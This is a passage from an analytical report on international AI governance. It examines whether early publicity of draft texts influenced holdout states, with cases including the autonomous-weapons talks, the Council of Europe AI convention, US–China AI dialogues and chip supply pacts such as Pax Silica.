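A reasonable estimate is therefore that 95 to 100 states supported binding rules at the conference. Under the two-thirds rule that treaty conferences can use, 86 of the 128 parties would have been enough. The supporters would have reached that number even if 12 of the 98 were not parties to the convention.

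Open drafts and repeated votes may have helped build this majority. The number of states ready to negotiate on the text rose by two-thirds in the year before the final session, but the campaign's lobbying of governments and armies' growing use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine and elsewhere may also have contributed. The states that joined the majority were mostly undecided or already sympathetic. Votes against the UN resolutions rose from three to five, as the United States and Israel joined Russia, Belarus and North Korea in opposing them.

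Factors other than publicity better explain the American and Russian opposition. The United States had not opposed the 2024 resolution, so its later vote looks like a hardening of its position, but the later resolutions went further and the new administration was turning against international rules on military AI in general. Russia had voted no from the start.

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had also publicly called for a binding instrument by the end of 2026. Canada's deadline for a landmine treaty had worked in 1997 partly because the treaty's supporters could go ahead without the states that refused. Under a consensus rule, a deadline puts more pressure on the majority, which has promised a result, than on a holdout that is content without one. This probably helps explain why treaty supporters gave up so much in the last twelve hours. Meyer told reporters that they could not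 leave "with empty hands".

Supporters could still do as Canada did and negotiate a treaty outside the convention. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots suggested the UN General Assembly as another place to negotiate, and Løvold argued afterwards that supporters would now have to look elsewhere. South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned that leaving the convention would divide states further. The public counts may influence this choice more than they influence the holdouts, since each government considering a separate treaty needs to know how many others would take part.

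### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, began work in 2022 on a binding treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel took part as observers that might later sign. US participation mattered because most of the world's leading AI companies were American.

The United States asked to hold the drafting in meetings open only to potential signatories, and the other governments agreed. This excluded campaign groups and companies from all but occasional plenary sessions. The press reported the arrangement in January 2023 and said that governments did not want their positions known, particularly because Washington had been trying to narrow the treaty from the first day. The Council still published a consolidated draft that July, so the public could see the text but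 not who had argued for which parts.

The main dispute was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. The United States, supported by the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel, wanted it to cover only public bodies. In mid-2023 the United States proposed that each state could "opt in" its companies when it signed or at any later time. The European Union preferred a treaty that covered companies unless a state opted out.

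A state could have exempted its companies under either arrangement, but the European one would have required it to announce the exemption publicly, whereas the American one would have exempted them by default. The two sides were partly arguing about who would bear the embarrassment of being seen to refuse. A treaty's wording can therefore reduce that embarrassment for a holdout, even after the text is public.

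The January 2024 plenary ended in stalemate. According to Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), a law firm's summary, the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to companies. The negotiators reached a compromise in March. Lamont wrote *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* (2024) before the final wording was published, but initial reports indicated that states would have wide freedom to decide how the treaty applied to the private sector. The compromise also excluded activities that protect national security. Campaigners had warned in an open letter that a text with both weaknesses would give people "little meaningful protection".

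Under the final text, each party must address the risks from private companies' AI, either by applying the treaty's obligations to those companies or by taking other appropriate measures. Each party must declare which it has chosen, so the European side kept some of the publicity it had wanted.

The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024. Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, Israel, the United States and the European Union signed that day. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. All five governments that had threatened to stay out had signed within about a year of the stalemate.

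Of the AI texts, this one most clearly succeeded in getting holdouts to sign, and its negotiations were the most private. But the privacy may not explain the signatures, because the five governments got most of what they had asked for, which would be reason enough to sign whether the talks were open or closed. The privacy also didn't last. Newspapers were reporting the American position more than a year before the compromise, and Washington neither softened it under criticism nor walked out. At most, the closed meetings let European governments give ground without the public following each step.

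Signing also did not bind the United States. Lamont doubted that the Senate would ratify any major new human rights treaty. If it would not, the Europeans had weakened the text to win over a government that could not fully join. The negotiators could not make the United States ratify, but they could have asked how likely ratification was before making concessions to get its signature.

### The Paris statement of February 2025

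France prepared a non-binding statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI for the international AI summit it hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Reporters obtained a draft before the leaders met, and some AI safety campaigners criticised it for giving little attention to catastrophic risks. About 60 countries, including China and India, endorsed the final version, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

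At the summit, the American vice president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could kill a promising industry. President Trump had taken office three weeks earlier and revoked his predecessor's main AI order on his first day. His administration, which was cancelling diversity and climate programmes, also disliked the terms "inclusive" and "sustainable". Its refusal fits the policy it had already announced, and there is no evidence that it would have signed if the draft had stayed private.

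Britain's refusal to sign the Paris statement was less predictable, because it had hosted the first summit in the series, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and signed that summit's declaration. A government spokesperson said Britain agreed with much of the Paris statement but wanted more practical clarity on global governance and more attention to national security. Britain did sign other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity. The government denied that it was following the United States, but the American refusal may have made its own easier, since Britain would not be the only large Western power to refuse.

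The early reports gave the British and American governments time to study the text and prepare their explanations, but both would have had a copy anyway. Critics outside government wanted stronger safety commitments, which was close to Britain's stated objection and almost the opposite of Washington's. France could hardly have satisfied both governments by changing the wording. Publicity therefore seems to have changed neither government's decision nor the text.

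### The Paris Call of November 2026

France tried a different approach on 9 November 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron brought together a much smaller group of governments, AI companies and researchers, who issued the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The discussions behind it went back to the G7 summit in Évian in June, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

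Six states signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026), which reproduces a list from the Canadian prime minister's office, names ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four non-profit organisations also signed.

The leaders of Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom took part in the meeting but are not on that list. The US Treasury Secretary also took part, but the United States did not sign. The Canadian technology site BetaKit noted that China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

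The signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating advanced models, to publish non-sensitive results in a shared repository, and to improve early warnings about serious incidents. Developers would let qualified outsiders test their systems and would have a way to shut those systems down. Governments would clarify who is liable for large-scale harm and give whistleblowers a secure channel. The French announcement set no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

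The governments that attended without signing did not publicly reject the text. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the help of Britain's AI Security Institute and planned to make AI a priority when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Britain may prefer a process that it leads. Takaichi's remark sounds more like a reservation about common rules, although Japan could hold that view and still sign a text this loose.

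The Call is open to new signatories, but no further government appears to have joined by 5 December. So far, publicity has not brought in the holdouts or changed the text. It is too early to count the missing signatures as refusals, because 5 December was less than four weeks after the launch and governments often take months to consult their ministries, even about a non-binding text.

The Call is unusual because it involves companies. France obtained promises from several important American developers (Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft and OpenAI) but not from their government. This makes the American refusal less damaging, but it may also make an American signature less likely, since the United States can free ride on the companies' promises. Coalition theory predicts that a text like the Call will attract governments that already agree with it, because it offers states few benefits that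 only members receive.

### The draft treaty on superintelligence

Researchers have also published complete treaties that no government has proposed. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has long warned about the dangers of superintelligence, released a draft agreement to prevent anyone from building it prematurely. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitors those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Leading companies had already exceeded the upper limit in 2023, so the treaty would stop the training of new frontier models.

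The draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. Because the members would not trust one another, inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. The researchers acknowledged that governments did not yet have the political will for such an agreement, and hoped the draft would guide further work.

No government is known to have adopted the draft as its own position, so there is no holdout whose response could be measured. Whether publishing it helps is largely a matter of argument. In favour of publishing, a full text makes people deal with problems that a slogan leaves out, such as what inspectors may see in a data centre and what happens when algorithms need fewer chips. It can save time if a crisis makes governments willing to negotiate. It also lets officials discuss an idea without committing to it, since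 none of them proposed it.

Unofficial authorship may also reduce reactive devaluation. In Ross's survey, Americans thought much better of a plan for nuclear cuts when they believed it came from unnamed experts rather than from Gorbachev. A Chinese official might likewise be more open to a researchers' draft than to the same text from the White House, though an American institute is less neutral than an unnamed expert.

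Sceptics can reply that a lack of wording seldom prevents a treaty. In 1997 Costa Rica circulated a detailed model convention on nuclear weapons at the United Nations, written by lawyers, scientists and campaigners. They updated it ten years later, but the nuclear powers never negotiated on it. The treaty banning nuclear weapons that 122 states adopted in 2017 was much simpler, and no nuclear power has joined it. A detailed draft can also give opponents clauses to attack before the idea has any powerful supporters, and a very strict one may lead holdouts to assume that every proposal for limits has the same aim.

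The model convention is good evidence that an unofficial text cannot create political will, but not that such a text does harm, because the nuclear powers had rejected disarmament on those terms long before anyone wrote it. Opponents of the rolling text on autonomous weapons gave it much more attention, even arguing over the order of two nouns, because they had authorised the chair to write it. The institute's draft has no such authorisation, so holdouts can ignore it until a government puts some of its clauses into a proposal of its own.

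## US–China AI talks announced before agreement

The draft treaty on superintelligence would depend on the United States and China, whose governments have so far agreed only on much smaller steps. Twice, the public heard about a smaller step before the two presidents met to settle it. In November 2023 a newspaper reported that the presidents were about to make a pledge on military AI, but they made no such pledge. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary announced a proposal on AI incidents, and within a week both governments had agreed to set up a channel for such incidents.

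### The pledge expected in 2023

Shortly before Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023, the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, published an exclusive report titled *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*. Citing two unnamed sources, Patrick, Magnier and Wang wrote that the presidents were "poised to pledge" a ban on AI in autonomous weapons, such as drones, and in the control of nuclear warheads.

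The presidents announced neither ban. They agreed that their governments should talk about the risks of AI, but they set up no formal discussions on nuclear command, according to a *New York Times* report quoted by Lawfare. Biden's aides said that his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, would instead keep talking to Wang Yi, China's chief foreign affairs official.

The newspaper may have been wrong. Lawfare took the advance reports as evidence that the United States was seeking a commitment on nuclear command, or at least a formal dialogue about it. A source who described that aim too hopefully could have led reporters to think China had accepted it. The claim about drones is especially doubtful, because the United States opposed a binding ban on autonomous weapons at the UN talks in Geneva and would have had to reverse its policy. The nuclear claim is easier to believe, since the United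 States had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop.

Lawfare's main explanation was that the United States had aimed too high. The two governments seemed to have had few direct conversations about military AI, they distrusted each other, and neither could easily have verified the other's compliance. This explanation can be tested, although almost any failed negotiation looks too ambitious afterwards. If the problem was a lack of preparation, China should have become more willing to make a narrow pledge after further talks, and it made one a year later.

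That later pledge is harder to reconcile with Lawfare's other two suggestions, that China had nothing new to gain and that reactive devaluation played a part. In November 2024 the idea was still American, and the United States is not known to have offered any new restraint in return. Either factor could have slowed China down in 2023, but something else must have changed before it agreed.

The newspaper report could have discouraged China from making the pledge by presenting its consent as settled and making Xi appear to accept an American text. But this would count as hardening only if China had been more willing to make the pledge before the report, and there is little evidence that it was. Before the summit, an expert at the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, had said that China was interested in discussing norms for AI. China was still willing to discuss them afterwards, so its position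 did not visibly change.

### The Lima statement, 2024

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to a White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. An official Chinese summary made the same point. KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), an NPR report, noted that China had never said this before.

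The presidents also called for "prudent and responsible" development of military AI, but set no definite limit on drones or other conventional weapons. In CNA's *Trump looms large over meeting between Biden and Xi*, Robert Daly of the Wilson Center called the nuclear commitment the first kind of nuclear agreement the United States had had with China.

Little is public about the private talks that led to the sentence on nuclear decisions. Sullivan and Wang met in Bangkok in January 2024 and in Beijing that August. The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but Asia Financial reported that these probably did not cover nuclear decisions. Separate talks on nuclear arms resumed briefly in November 2023, but China suspended them in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. The two sides therefore most likely worked out the sentence through the contacts between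 Sullivan and Wang, though neither government has published a record of those contacts.

China accepted this one sentence, which required no inspections and no change to its arsenal, while refusing wider talks about its nuclear weapons. The timing may also have helped. Biden had two months left in office, and Xi used the meeting to say China was ready to work with the incoming Trump administration. A modest agreement would have supported that message while conceding little.

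Quiet diplomacy produced an agreement after a publicised attempt had failed. This comparison is better than most because both attempts involved the same two leaders and much the same nuclear commitment. But by 2024 the two sides had been talking for another year, the pledge no longer included drones, and Biden was about to leave office. Any of these differences could explain the result, even if publicity had no effect.

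### The proposal and the agreement, 2026

The governments of Presidents Trump and Xi discussed an AI dialogue around the Beijing summit in May 2026, but Washington did not advertise it as one of the main results. Hindustan Times' *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement* lists agreements on trade, Iran and North Korea, but none on AI. Reuters reported the planned dialogue in July.

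On 20 September, Scott Bessent presented the "notification mechanism" as an American proposal and did not claim that China had accepted it. ABC News quoted him as saying it was very important for the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency" with each other.

China's account left out the mechanism but disclosed the talks on AI, which China Daily put in the headline of *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

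Xi was more forthcoming at the White House four days later. He said the two sides could continue their dialogue on AI and "exchange views on its risks and benefits", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). He also said they should draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other", which was probably a complaint about American chip export controls.

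On 25 September, the last day of the visit, AP's *Xi says he'll see Trump again soon* (2026) still reported no major breakthrough on AI safety. At about 11.30 that night, Washington time, the White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Beijing did not immediately comment, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. About six hours after the fact sheet, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, confirmed both parts of the agreement.

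The two governments described their main commitments in almost identical words. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which reprints the American fact sheet, gives the purpose of the dialogue as "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" (super intelligence). Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) has the same phrase, with "AI" instead of "SI". Negotiators had evidently agreed on the text, even though the White House published it first.

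The United States and China did not agree on what to call AI. The White House said the presidents had "agreed to use the term" super intelligence, and Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" it. Beijing would not confirm the agreement but avoided a public argument. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", and Chinese officials kept writing "AI". The new name mattered little to China, however, and it might have reacted more sharply to a false claim about chips or weapons.

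Neither government defined the incidents that the channel was for. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear how serious an incident would have to be or what each side would tell the other. The change of name from "notification mechanism" to "communication channel" may be significant, because a notification system normally commits each government to reporting certain events, whereas a channel only gives them a way to do so. If the change was deliberate, the United States had weakened its proposal to suit China, but the negotiators may have used both names for the same loose idea.

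### Did the announcement move China?

China went from silence to agreement in six days. Bessent's announcement may have prompted this, but China might well have stayed silent even if it had already decided to accept, so that Xi could announce the result. In a pre-summit analysis summarised by the Greek news site Newsbomb, CNN explained that China's diplomatic practice calls for extensive negotiation before a summit to secure the results in advance. CNN did not expect a major AI agreement but thought limited steps would be a good outcome.

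Other signs also suggest that an agreement was already close. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, called the mechanism an "initial outcome" as soon as Bessent announced it. Xi's remarks on 24 September contain nearly the same phrase about risks and benefits as the final text, so the two sides had probably drafted at least the passage on the dialogue by then. China also had no known objection to such a step.

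The channel was probably less settled than the dialogue. Berkowitz reported that Bessent had concentrated on creating the channel during the weekend talks before the summit. If publicity had an effect, it was most likely on this part of the agreement. But Bessent also put the proposal to the Chinese delegation in person, and China could have accepted it regardless of what he told reporters. Crediting the announcement would require evidence that China would otherwise have refused or delayed, and neither government has released any.

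The announcement may have put more pressure on Washington than on Beijing. Trump had been resisting calls to slow AI development, but his own Treasury Secretary had publicly proposed a safety measure, so dropping it would have been awkward. This pressure was probably slight, because a channel for incidents would not slow development.

The two governments were most likely already close to an agreement at the time of the September announcement. China also had wider reasons to want a friendly summit, including tariff reductions and a longer trade truce.

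In 2023, the newspaper reported what China was going to agree to, so China seemed to have pulled out of a deal when no pledge followed. In 2026, Bessent announced only what the United States had offered, which left China free to accept, amend or ignore it. Bargaining theory suggests that announcing only one's own offer is safer. However, the 2023 pledge would have restricted weapons, while the 2026 proposal was for a way to exchange information, and that difference alone could explain why only the 2026 proposal succeeded.

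### Human control in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. According to the Chinese readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, 2026), Xi said the two countries should prevent AI's security risks and "ensure that AI is always under human control". The readout did not mention military AI, the new dialogue or the incident channel. It used the term "AI" in Xi's remarks and "super intelligence" in Trump's.

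The White House had still not released its own readout when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared the next day. The American account came from Bessent in a television interview on 20 November. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

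Bessent also described the understanding more narrowly in the same interview, saying that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement. If a drone selected and attacked a single vehicle, the broader version would require a person to take part because the attack involves a military decision. The narrower version might not, since such an attack is hardly a major operation. Neither version specifies whether a person must approve each attack or could approve a whole campaign at the start.

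Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations. A person would then be involved in the decision but have little control over it. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

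| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Echoed the American statement |
| Washington, September 2026 | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", next exchange "by November", channel for "SI incidents" | "AI Dialogue", next exchange "in November", channel for "AI incidents" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans "always" involved in military decisions, according to Bessent | AI "always under human control", with no mention of military use |

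Bessent's broader version resembles what the *South China Morning Post* had predicted three years earlier, but there is much less evidence that China accepted it than that China accepted the Lima statement. In Lima, both governments put the same specific commitment in writing. After Shenzhen, one American official described a wide military commitment, while China's readout stated a general principle that Xi had already expressed in September and that does not imply acceptance of Bessent's account.

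Xi also had an immediate reason to sound cooperative. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* described his warm welcome of Trump as an attempt to contain the dispute over chip export controls, which Washington had tightened three days earlier. His remarks on AI are therefore weak evidence that American publicity changed Chinese policy.

The United States had not asked for a treaty at that week's review conference on autonomous weapons in Geneva, which also suggests that the understanding meant little. A government can favour human control and still oppose a binding rule that defines it, but if it does, other states have little reason to treat the understanding as a firm limit.

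### Other governments and the G20

There is little sign so far that these agreements changed other governments' behaviour. After Lima, Russia was the only one of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty that had not promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, and it is not known to have followed China's example.

Chen expected the 2026 notification mechanism to set "a precedent that other countries may follow". Other countries cannot join the channel because it is bilateral, but they could set up their own. The signatories of the Paris Call also promised better warnings about incidents, but discussions of that initiative had begun three months before Bessent's announcement.

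The Shenzhen understanding did not soften Russia's opposition to negotiations in Geneva either, but that conference ended less than a day after Bessent's interview, too soon for a fair test. Vladimir Putin had met Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on the 19th. Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026), a Romanian report, described a joint statement by the three leaders on strategic stability, international security and energy, but did not mention AI.

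As of 5 December, the G20 summit near Miami was due on 14 and 15 December, and Trump had said that Xi would attend, according to the Russian report *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (AiF, 2026). New technologies are among the summit's main topics, so the two presidents could use it to put the Shenzhen understanding in writing.

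## Compute and chip supply pacts

While the United States and China were arranging talks with each other on AI, each was also recruiting other countries into its own group. Both groups promise their members investment, technology or training, which few AI safety texts do. They therefore partly test whether club benefits draw outsiders in. The test is only partial because members accept little restraint, so a state gives up much less by joining than it would by accepting a limit on its AI development.

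### The growth of Pax Silica

Pax Silica, a US State Department initiative, aims to build AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres, that depend less on China. Seven governments signed its non-binding declaration at the launch in December 2025, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) by ITIF, a Washington technology think tank. Qatar became the eighth signatory a month later, MeriTalk reported. Simanjuntak (2026), in a brief for the Asia Society Policy Institute, counted 24 by the second summit, in late June 2026.

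| Date | Joined |
|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |
| January 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates |
| February 2026 | India |
| April 2026 | Philippines |
| May 2026 | Norway |
| Before the June summit, date unclear | Finland, Sweden |
| Summit week, June 2026 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama |

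These names add up to 23, so the table probably omits one. Other counts differ slightly. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) gives 22 after nine governments joined in June, whereas MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) says the State Department named ten new signatories. ITIF's count for August was 25.

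The founders of Pax Silica signed its declaration at the launch, so every later member could read the final terms and see who had already joined. Pax Silica is therefore good evidence of an open pact's appeal to outsiders, but much weaker evidence of how they respond to an unsigned draft, when they know neither the final terms nor the membership.

Early publicity played a small part in individual accessions. A few days before the announcement, Banjo (2026) reported in *US to announce Norway's inclusion in Pax Silica group* that Norway planned to join. Norway had presumably decided by then, so the report is unlikely to have influenced the decision.

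Membership grew from ten in February to about 24 in June. Tipping models predict acceleration like this, but signatures would also cluster at a summit even if no government cared what the others did, because a summit gives them all a date to sign. Several of the June signatories also belong to the EU and had reason to move together.

On 15 November, the United States and the nine other governments that had joined by February signed the San Francisco Declaration, which describes the technologies and infrastructure they want to protect and proposes five working groups. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the text and the list of signatories, which includes none of the later members. Those members may not have had the chance to sign, because the signatories met at what the State Department called a "Founders Retreat".

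### What members gain

Members of Pax Silica have access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects, according to *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. At the June summit, Jacob Helberg, the American official who designed Pax Silica, added more concrete benefits. Jewish Insider listed a system to speed up shipments of AI-related goods, backed by $50 million in American funding, and a training programme with Stanford University. He also announced a joint economic security zone in Kazakhstan to protect mineral supplies.

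The United States can offer much of this to countries that stay out. Malaysia and Cambodia signed trade agreements with Washington in October 2025, and Indonesia signed one in February 2026, all with important provisions on critical minerals. Simanjuntak argued that such deals give Southeast Asian governments much of the investment and market access they want without formally aligning them with the United States. By June, Singapore and the Philippines were the only countries in the region that had joined Pax Silica. The Philippines had also received a 4,000-acre industrial zone that anchored its commitment.

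Treating Pax Silica as a club has a serious weakness. If outsiders can each negotiate their own access, they don't need to join to get the benefit, and a growing membership gives them less reason to sign.

Southeast Asian governments also worried about being seen to side with Washington, and public opinion does not explain which of them signed. In a 2026 regional survey cited by Simanjuntak, 76.8 per cent of Filipino respondents would choose the United States over China if forced to, but 66.3 per cent of Singaporeans would choose China. Singapore, which has close military ties with the United States, had still signed, and Simanjuntak saw the declaration as an easy way to stay on good terms with both powers.

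Members cannot be sure of the benefits either. In June 2026 the United States suddenly restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models on national security grounds. India, a member since February, asked for reassurance that this would not happen again. The United States later reversed the decision, but the episode showed that signing did not guarantee access to American AI. Nine or ten governments still joined in June, so it evidently did not deter those about to sign.

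### The Netherlands, Taiwan and Canada

The Netherlands took part in the December launch without signing, which some early reports obscured. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, for example, listed it with the countries inaugurating the pact, but ITIF's list of the seven original signatories does not include it. The Netherlands joined on 23 June 2026, the same day as the EU, Germany and Greece, according to Stratfor's *EU, U.S., China* (2026), which cited the *Financial Times*.

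The Government of the Netherlands (2026) explained the decision mainly by the benefits it expected, which were more financing for AI, more high-tech jobs and a more resilient supply chain, from raw materials to finished products. (Its notice gives the month of the decision as July, apparently by mistake.) It also hoped to keep its leading role in the chip industry, and said the participation of the European Commission and other EU members was important.

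A government would be unlikely to cite American pressure as one of its reasons, but the Netherlands had faced such pressure for years. The Dutch company ASML makes the world's most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. Since Donald Trump's first term, the United States had been urging the Dutch to keep these machines from China. It could also apply its own export rules to foreign equipment that contains American technology. In December 2024 it extended those rules but exempted Dutch and Japanese exports, because both countries had adopted similar controls. The Netherlands therefore had good reason to stay close to the United States, whatever Pax Silica offered.

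American pressure already existed in December 2025, so it does not easily explain why the Dutch waited six months to sign. In February, a new government took over from the caretaker one that had been in office at the launch. By June, the EU was also ready to join, so signing no longer separated the Netherlands from its main partners. American pressure may well have made the Dutch want to join eventually, but the new government and the EU's decision better explain the timing.

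A dispute over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, could have made holdouts either more or less willing to join. After the Dutch government took control of the company in autumn 2025, China blocked exports of its chips, and European carmakers began to run short. The episode made diversified supply chains more attractive, but also showed what China could do to a country that offended it.

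Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips but has not signed the Pax Silica declaration. It attended the launch as a guest and later endorsed the principles in a separate joint statement, according to Startmag's *All about Pax Silica*. Most members do not recognise Taiwan as a state, which probably explains why it has not signed more than any reluctance on its part.

Canada was also a guest at the launch and does not appear in the published lists of members. It attended an American-led meeting on critical minerals in February 2026, according to S&P Global, so it was not avoiding cooperation on supply chains altogether. Its trade dispute with the Trump administration may have discouraged it from aligning publicly with the United States, though this is a guess.

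On 25 June, Estonia became an observer rather than a full member and signed only a separate statement on AI, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026). Thirty-five governments signed that statement, which favours growth over strict regulation. An option like this lets a hesitant ally show goodwill with little commitment, though it may also reduce the pressure to become a full member.

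### South Korea and the Chip 4 proposal

An earlier American plan became public well before its intended members had agreed to anything. In March 2022, South Korean newspapers reported that the United States had proposed a semiconductor group, soon known as Chip 4, with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The four governments had not yet settled what the group would do or what to call it.

South Korea hesitated most. About 60 per cent of its chip exports went to mainland China and Hong Kong, and its two largest chipmakers, Samsung and SK Hynix, made a large share of their memory chips in China. In July, newspapers reported that the Americans wanted an answer by the end of August. This made the deadline public and gave China a few weeks to influence the decision. The Chinese foreign ministry urged Seoul to consider its long-term interests. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, warned that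 it would be "commercial suicide" for South Korea to cut itself off from such a large market.

In August, the South Korean government agreed to attend a preparatory meeting. Its foreign minister, Park Jin, told his Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, that Seoul did not intend to exclude any country. Officials avoided the word "alliance" and described the group as a forum for discussing supply chains. The four sides held a preliminary meeting in September and a video meeting of senior officials the following February, but the meetings produced few visible results.

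South Korea took part while helping to reduce the proposal to something China could tolerate. The publicity gave China time to apply pressure before Seoul had committed, but Samsung and SK Hynix would have had the same factories to protect if the talks had stayed private. Seoul did not harden its position. President Yoon Suk-yeol, who took office in May 2022, wanted closer relations with the United States than his predecessor did, which probably explains why South Korea attended despite the warnings.

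South Korea signed the Pax Silica declaration on the first day, in December 2025. One plausible reason for the change is that the new group was easier to join, because South Korea was one of seven signatories instead of one of four and did not have to sign alongside Taiwan. A more pro-American government cannot explain the change, since Lee Jae-myung, who was president by then, was keener than Yoon to repair relations with China.

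### The chip-equipment understanding of 2023

On 27 January 2023, officials from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in Washington to restrict exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. Bloomberg reported it almost at once, but the governments made no formal announcement. The Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, said the subject was so sensitive that his government would say very little about it.

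The Netherlands and Japan then introduced the restrictions as national measures. On 8 March the Dutch trade minister told parliament about new licensing rules in a letter that named neither China nor ASML. On 31 March Japan announced controls on 23 types of equipment and denied targeting any particular country. This fits Kurizaki's argument that a government can yield more easily when its public does not see it giving in to a demand. The newspaper reports had made it harder to present the restrictions as purely national decisions, but critics had no joint text to attack.

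China was the target of the understanding, so nobody wanted it to join. China focused its pressure on Japan and the Netherlands, the two governments that had not yet put their rules into force. The Chinese ambassador in The Hague warned that the restrictions would have consequences, and China's foreign minister, Qin Gang, urged his Japanese counterpart not to help the United States contain the Chinese chip industry. On 3 July, three days after the Dutch published their detailed rules, China announced export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. It cited national security and did not mention the Dutch rules, although the timing suggests a connection. Japan and the Netherlands still went ahead with their restrictions.

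The Japanese controls took effect in July and the Dutch ones in September, which gave Chinese companies more than seven months after the reports to buy equipment. China's share of ASML's sales of new machines rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third. ASML attributed much of the rise to older orders, mostly for less advanced machines, so stockpiling can explain only part of the increase.

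### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China publicised its proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) almost a year before anyone signed it. It announced the proposal on 26 July 2025, with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025). The proposal did not win formal approval that year, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). In mid-June 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) still described WAICO as a proposed organisation.

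Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs named Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among them. Other founders include Brazil, Cuba and Serbia. By 12 August the number had reached 38, according to Sytnik's (2026) column *Интеллектуальное большинство* in the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*. Bangladesh chose to be an observer. *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, in The Business Times, notes that no G7 or EU country has joined.

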